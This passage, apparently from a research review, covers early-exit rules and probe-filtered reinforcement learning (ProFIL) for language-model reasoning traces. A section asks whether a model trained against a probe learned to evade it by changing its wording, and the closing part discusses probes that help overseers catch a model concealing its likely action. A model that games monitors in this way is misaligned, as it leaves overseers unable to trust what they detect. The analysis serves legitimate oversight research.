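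Fu and colleagues also prove that an answer which stays the same for long enough will match the eventual one. The proof assumes that the model's next-token probabilities settle down, and the number of trial answers it requires grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. An error of 0.1 requires hundreds of trial answers, far more than practical rules use. Fewer trial answers can mislead, as in Mo and colleagues' example of a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times in a row.

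The spacing between trial answers also differs between versions of Dynasor. *TERMINATOR* (2026) describes intervals of 32 or 64 tokens, while Koh and colleagues used 256. Three matching answers therefore span 64, 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning, so results for one version may not apply to another.

### Stopping on a probe

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once their probe's confidence in any option reached a threshold. They then used the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, which correspond to other thresholds.

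A model that keeps 97% of its original accuracy can still make many more mistakes. If it was originally right 90% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 87.3%, and its errors would rise by more than a quarter.

Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's current answer matched its final one. Using the probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should stop reasoning saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on numerical questions lowered accuracy by about 4%. A single probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as separate probes for each, which would make the method easier to set up. But they compared the method only with stopping at random, which is easy to beat.

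Scalena and colleagues used a better baseline, cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length. Their own method stops once the probe has predicted a final guess a set number of times in a row, then forces an answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b was right 80% of the time with full traces. Stopping at the first prediction saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of that accuracy, while waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Fixed cuts lowered accuracy to as little as 57%.

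The same probe performed worse on some unfamiliar questions. On ZebraLogic, it cut token use by only 6%, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The abstract's saving of up to 55% is the highest median for any combination of model and questions, and the paper's conclusion gives 35%. The probes sometimes fired too early, and the researchers warn that even a small share of premature answers may be unacceptable in medicine or law.

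### How much could a perfect rule gain?

Early exit could also improve accuracy by stopping a model before it abandons a correct answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* estimates how much accuracy could improve this way. Zhou, Rong and Lin had saved forced answers at 512-token intervals, so they could calculate what each stopping rule would have returned. They added 48 tokens to a rule's total for every forced answer it used. For comparison, they included a perfect rule, which uses the answer key to stop at the first correct answer.

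| Rule | 1.5B model: accuracy (%) | Tokens | 7B model: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 77.3 | 2,808 | 77.5 | 3,015 |
| Perfect rule | 79.1 | 1,713 | 80.0 | 1,836 |
| Stop when a trained model predicts that the answer is getting worse | 74.5 | 2,624 | 73.8 | 2,767 |
| Vote among saved answers | 71.8 | 3,087 | 65.0 | 3,315 |
| Stop at two matching answers | 65.5 | 1,625 | 61.3 | 1,535 |

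The perfect rule raised accuracy by 1.8 points on the smaller model (95% interval 0 to 4.5) and by 2.5 points on the larger one (0 to 6.2). Each gain amounts to two traces, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. The rule also saved 39% of the tokens, so these models had much more to gain in token savings than in accuracy.

The researchers could replay 44 versions of rules, both their own and published ones, on the smaller model and 21 on the larger one. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the smaller model, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 points.

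An operator may still accept a loss in exchange for a saving. Using the earlier symbols, c is the chance that the eventual answer is right and s the chance that the current answer is right. If K is the expected number of tokens remaining and λ the accuracy the operator would give up to save one token, stopping is worthwhile when

c − s < λK.

Suppose continuing to reason would use another 1,000 tokens and raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 92%. Stopping makes sense for anyone who would rather save the tokens than gain the two percentage points.

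### Why the results differ

This replay did not include DEER, because Zhou and colleagues had not saved the token probabilities that confidence rules need. It therefore did not directly test DEER's reported gains in accuracy, which seem to conflict with its results. Their checkpoints were also about ten times as far apart as ordinary reasoning steps, so two published rules never triggered at their original settings. They describe the results as a test of their own set-up, not of the published methods.

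The limit of about two points is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any rule that uses those traces and checkpoints, including one based on confidence. Spacing the checkpoints more closely would probably raise the limit slightly, since it would catch more correct answers that the model held only briefly.

How a study treats unfinished traces also affects the apparent benefit. Zhou and colleagues forced an answer from every trace that reached the 4,096-token limit, including 44% of traces in one run of the 1.5B model. If they had counted those traces as wrong, any rule that extracted an answer earlier would have seemed to improve accuracy. Some models also continue reasoning after an inserted end marker. That extra reasoning could produce gains, and a study that counts only tokens inside the trace will overstate the saving. Either effect could contribute to DEER's results.

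The savings also depend on the questions. The largest saving in Boppana and colleagues' main results came from MMLU-Redux, where DeepSeek-R1 could often give its eventual answer from the start. The mathematics problems in the replay left less reasoning to cut, because the 1.5B model's forced answers were right only 30% of the time after 512 tokens. Scalena and colleagues' analysis excludes questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removes the easiest savings.

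### Training a model to write less after its answer

Early exit leaves the model unchanged. Parekh and Goyal's ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning) instead trains the model, using a probe to select the traces it learns from.

They applied their first-correct rule to traces from an untrained copy of the model to label each step as performative or not. They then trained an attention probe to predict these labels from the copy's activations. On new traces, the probe's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the task. They froze both the copy and the probe for the rest of the training.

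The reinforcement learning uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several traces for each question, here eight, and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. The frozen copy reads each trace, and the probe scores its steps. If the average score p̄ is below a threshold τ, the trace keeps its usual reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Otherwise, its reward is 0:

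r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

For traces that pass the filter, the strength of the training signal is

A = (r̃ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r̃ across the group. For the others, A is 0.

Suppose four of the eight traces are correct and the filter rejects two of those. The two remaining correct traces each get a signal of about +1.7, compared with +1 without the filter, so the model learns more strongly from them. Rejected traces, including wrong ones, have no direct effect, so a wrong trace with a high probe score doesn't get the negative signal that other wrong traces get.

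The table compares ProFIL with the same training without the filter. "Flagged" means the probe's score was at least 0.9. The figures are shares of traces, except for tool use, where they are the average share of planning blocks within a trace.

| Task | Flagged, no filter (%) | Flagged, ProFIL (%) | Accuracy, no filter (%) | Accuracy, ProFIL (%) | Change in trace length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
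| GSM8K | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 | −19 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 | −4 |
| Tool use | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 | −18 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 | +5 |

Parekh and Goyal summarise the effect as a reduction of 11–100%. The 100% figure comes from GSM8K, where flagged traces fell from three to none among 500 problems. The 11% figure comes from tool use, where the 95% intervals overlap. Only LiveCodeBench shows a large and statistically clear fall.

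LiveCodeBench is also where accuracy fell, from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of four problems out of 131. Those figures come from the final models, which gave their most likely answers. The paper's main table instead shows a rise from 30% to 37%, because it uses the highest accuracy each model reached in checks during training, with randomly sampled answers. Parekh and Goyal report both results and acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on which one a reader uses. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain either result.

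The labels may contribute to the lower accuracy. Under the first-correct rule, only traces that reach a correct answer can have performative steps, so the probe may partly learn to recognise correct traces. Without the filter, the third of LiveCodeBench traces with the highest probe scores were right about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the lowest third. Parekh and Goyal call the high-scoring text a "confidence ritual", but how the labels are defined could explain much of this difference. A filter that rejects high scores would then discard correct traces more often than wrong ones.

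The labels also mark every check made after the first correct answer as wasted. The model isn't given the correct answer while it reasons, so it may learn to check less even when its first answer is wrong.

To test whether shorter traces alone explain the results, Parekh and Goyal trained another model on LiveCodeBench with a penalty for each character. Its traces were shorter than ProFIL's, but the probe flagged 37.4% of them, up from 26.7%. The intervals for the length penalty and ordinary training overlap, so the penalty may not have increased the share of flagged traces. ProFIL also had fewer flagged traces than ordinary training among traces of similar length. Length therefore doesn't explain ProFIL's effect. The model with the penalty had the highest final accuracy of the three, 22.9%.

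### Did the model learn to fool the probe?

A model trained against a probe might learn to lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. In ProFIL, the probe reads the frozen copy's activations, so the model cannot lower the score by changing how it represents its reasoning, but it can still change its wording. In ordinary training, 72% of the high-scoring LiveCodeBench traces repeated a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", compared with 3% of the low-scoring ones. None of ProFIL's traces did this. The model may have stopped repeating itself, or it may have dropped the headings and repeated itself in another form.

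In one of several checks, Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 rate LiveCodeBench traces without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of them as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. This is the best evidence that the text changed in a way a reader would notice.

A second judge compared pairs of traces and picked the one with more padding for its length. It picked the trace from ordinary training in 71% of pairs for GSM8K, 72% for tool use, 58% for MMLU-Redux and 57% for LiveCodeBench. These results do not match the probe's pattern. The difference was clear on GSM8K, where the probe had flagged almost nothing, but small on LiveCodeBench, where the probe's measure fell most.

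The researchers also made new forced-answer labels for LiveCodeBench traces and tested the original probe on them. Its AUC was 1.000 before, during and after the model's training. They take this as evidence that the model had not learned to evade the probe. But the AUC on new traces was only 0.928 when they first trained the probe, and the paper doesn't explain why it did better on traces from a changed model.

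Finally, they trained a new probe on the updated model. It flagged 29.0% of traces after ordinary training and 6.9% after ProFIL, close to the original probe's 26.7% and 7.6%. Together, these checks make simple evasion unlikely on LiveCodeBench, but the results for the other tasks depend mostly on the paired comparisons.

### What a probe could add for someone reading traces

Boppana and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain why a trace may not promptly show which answer the model is leaning towards. In Grice's account, a cooperative speaker is relevant, truthful and clear, and says no more and no less than necessary. Training that rewards correct answers tends to encourage relevance and truth, but does little to make a model brief or to make it state a conclusion as soon as it reaches one.

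A probe running beside a text monitor could supply some of the information missing from the text. If the probe confidently predicts that a model will call a certain tool while the model still describes the choice as open, an overseer could pause the model before it acts. The mismatch would justify a closer look, but it would not prove concealment, because the probe doesn't explain the choice and its prediction could still change.

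The overseer would need either the model's activations, to run a probe, or a service that accepts an edited trace, to force an answer. Readers of traces often lack this access. Customers of a company that provides only summaries have neither kind, although the company itself could use both methods. Many probes also need a list of possible answers, which is easy to write for an exam question or a choice of tools but much harder for a harmful plan that nobody has anticipated.

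Using the measurements to save tokens can also make oversight harder. Early exit cuts off text that might have revealed a mistake or a change of answer. A developer who trains a model against a probe should keep a second probe out of training, because a low score on the first may only mean that the model has learned to avoid high scores on it.
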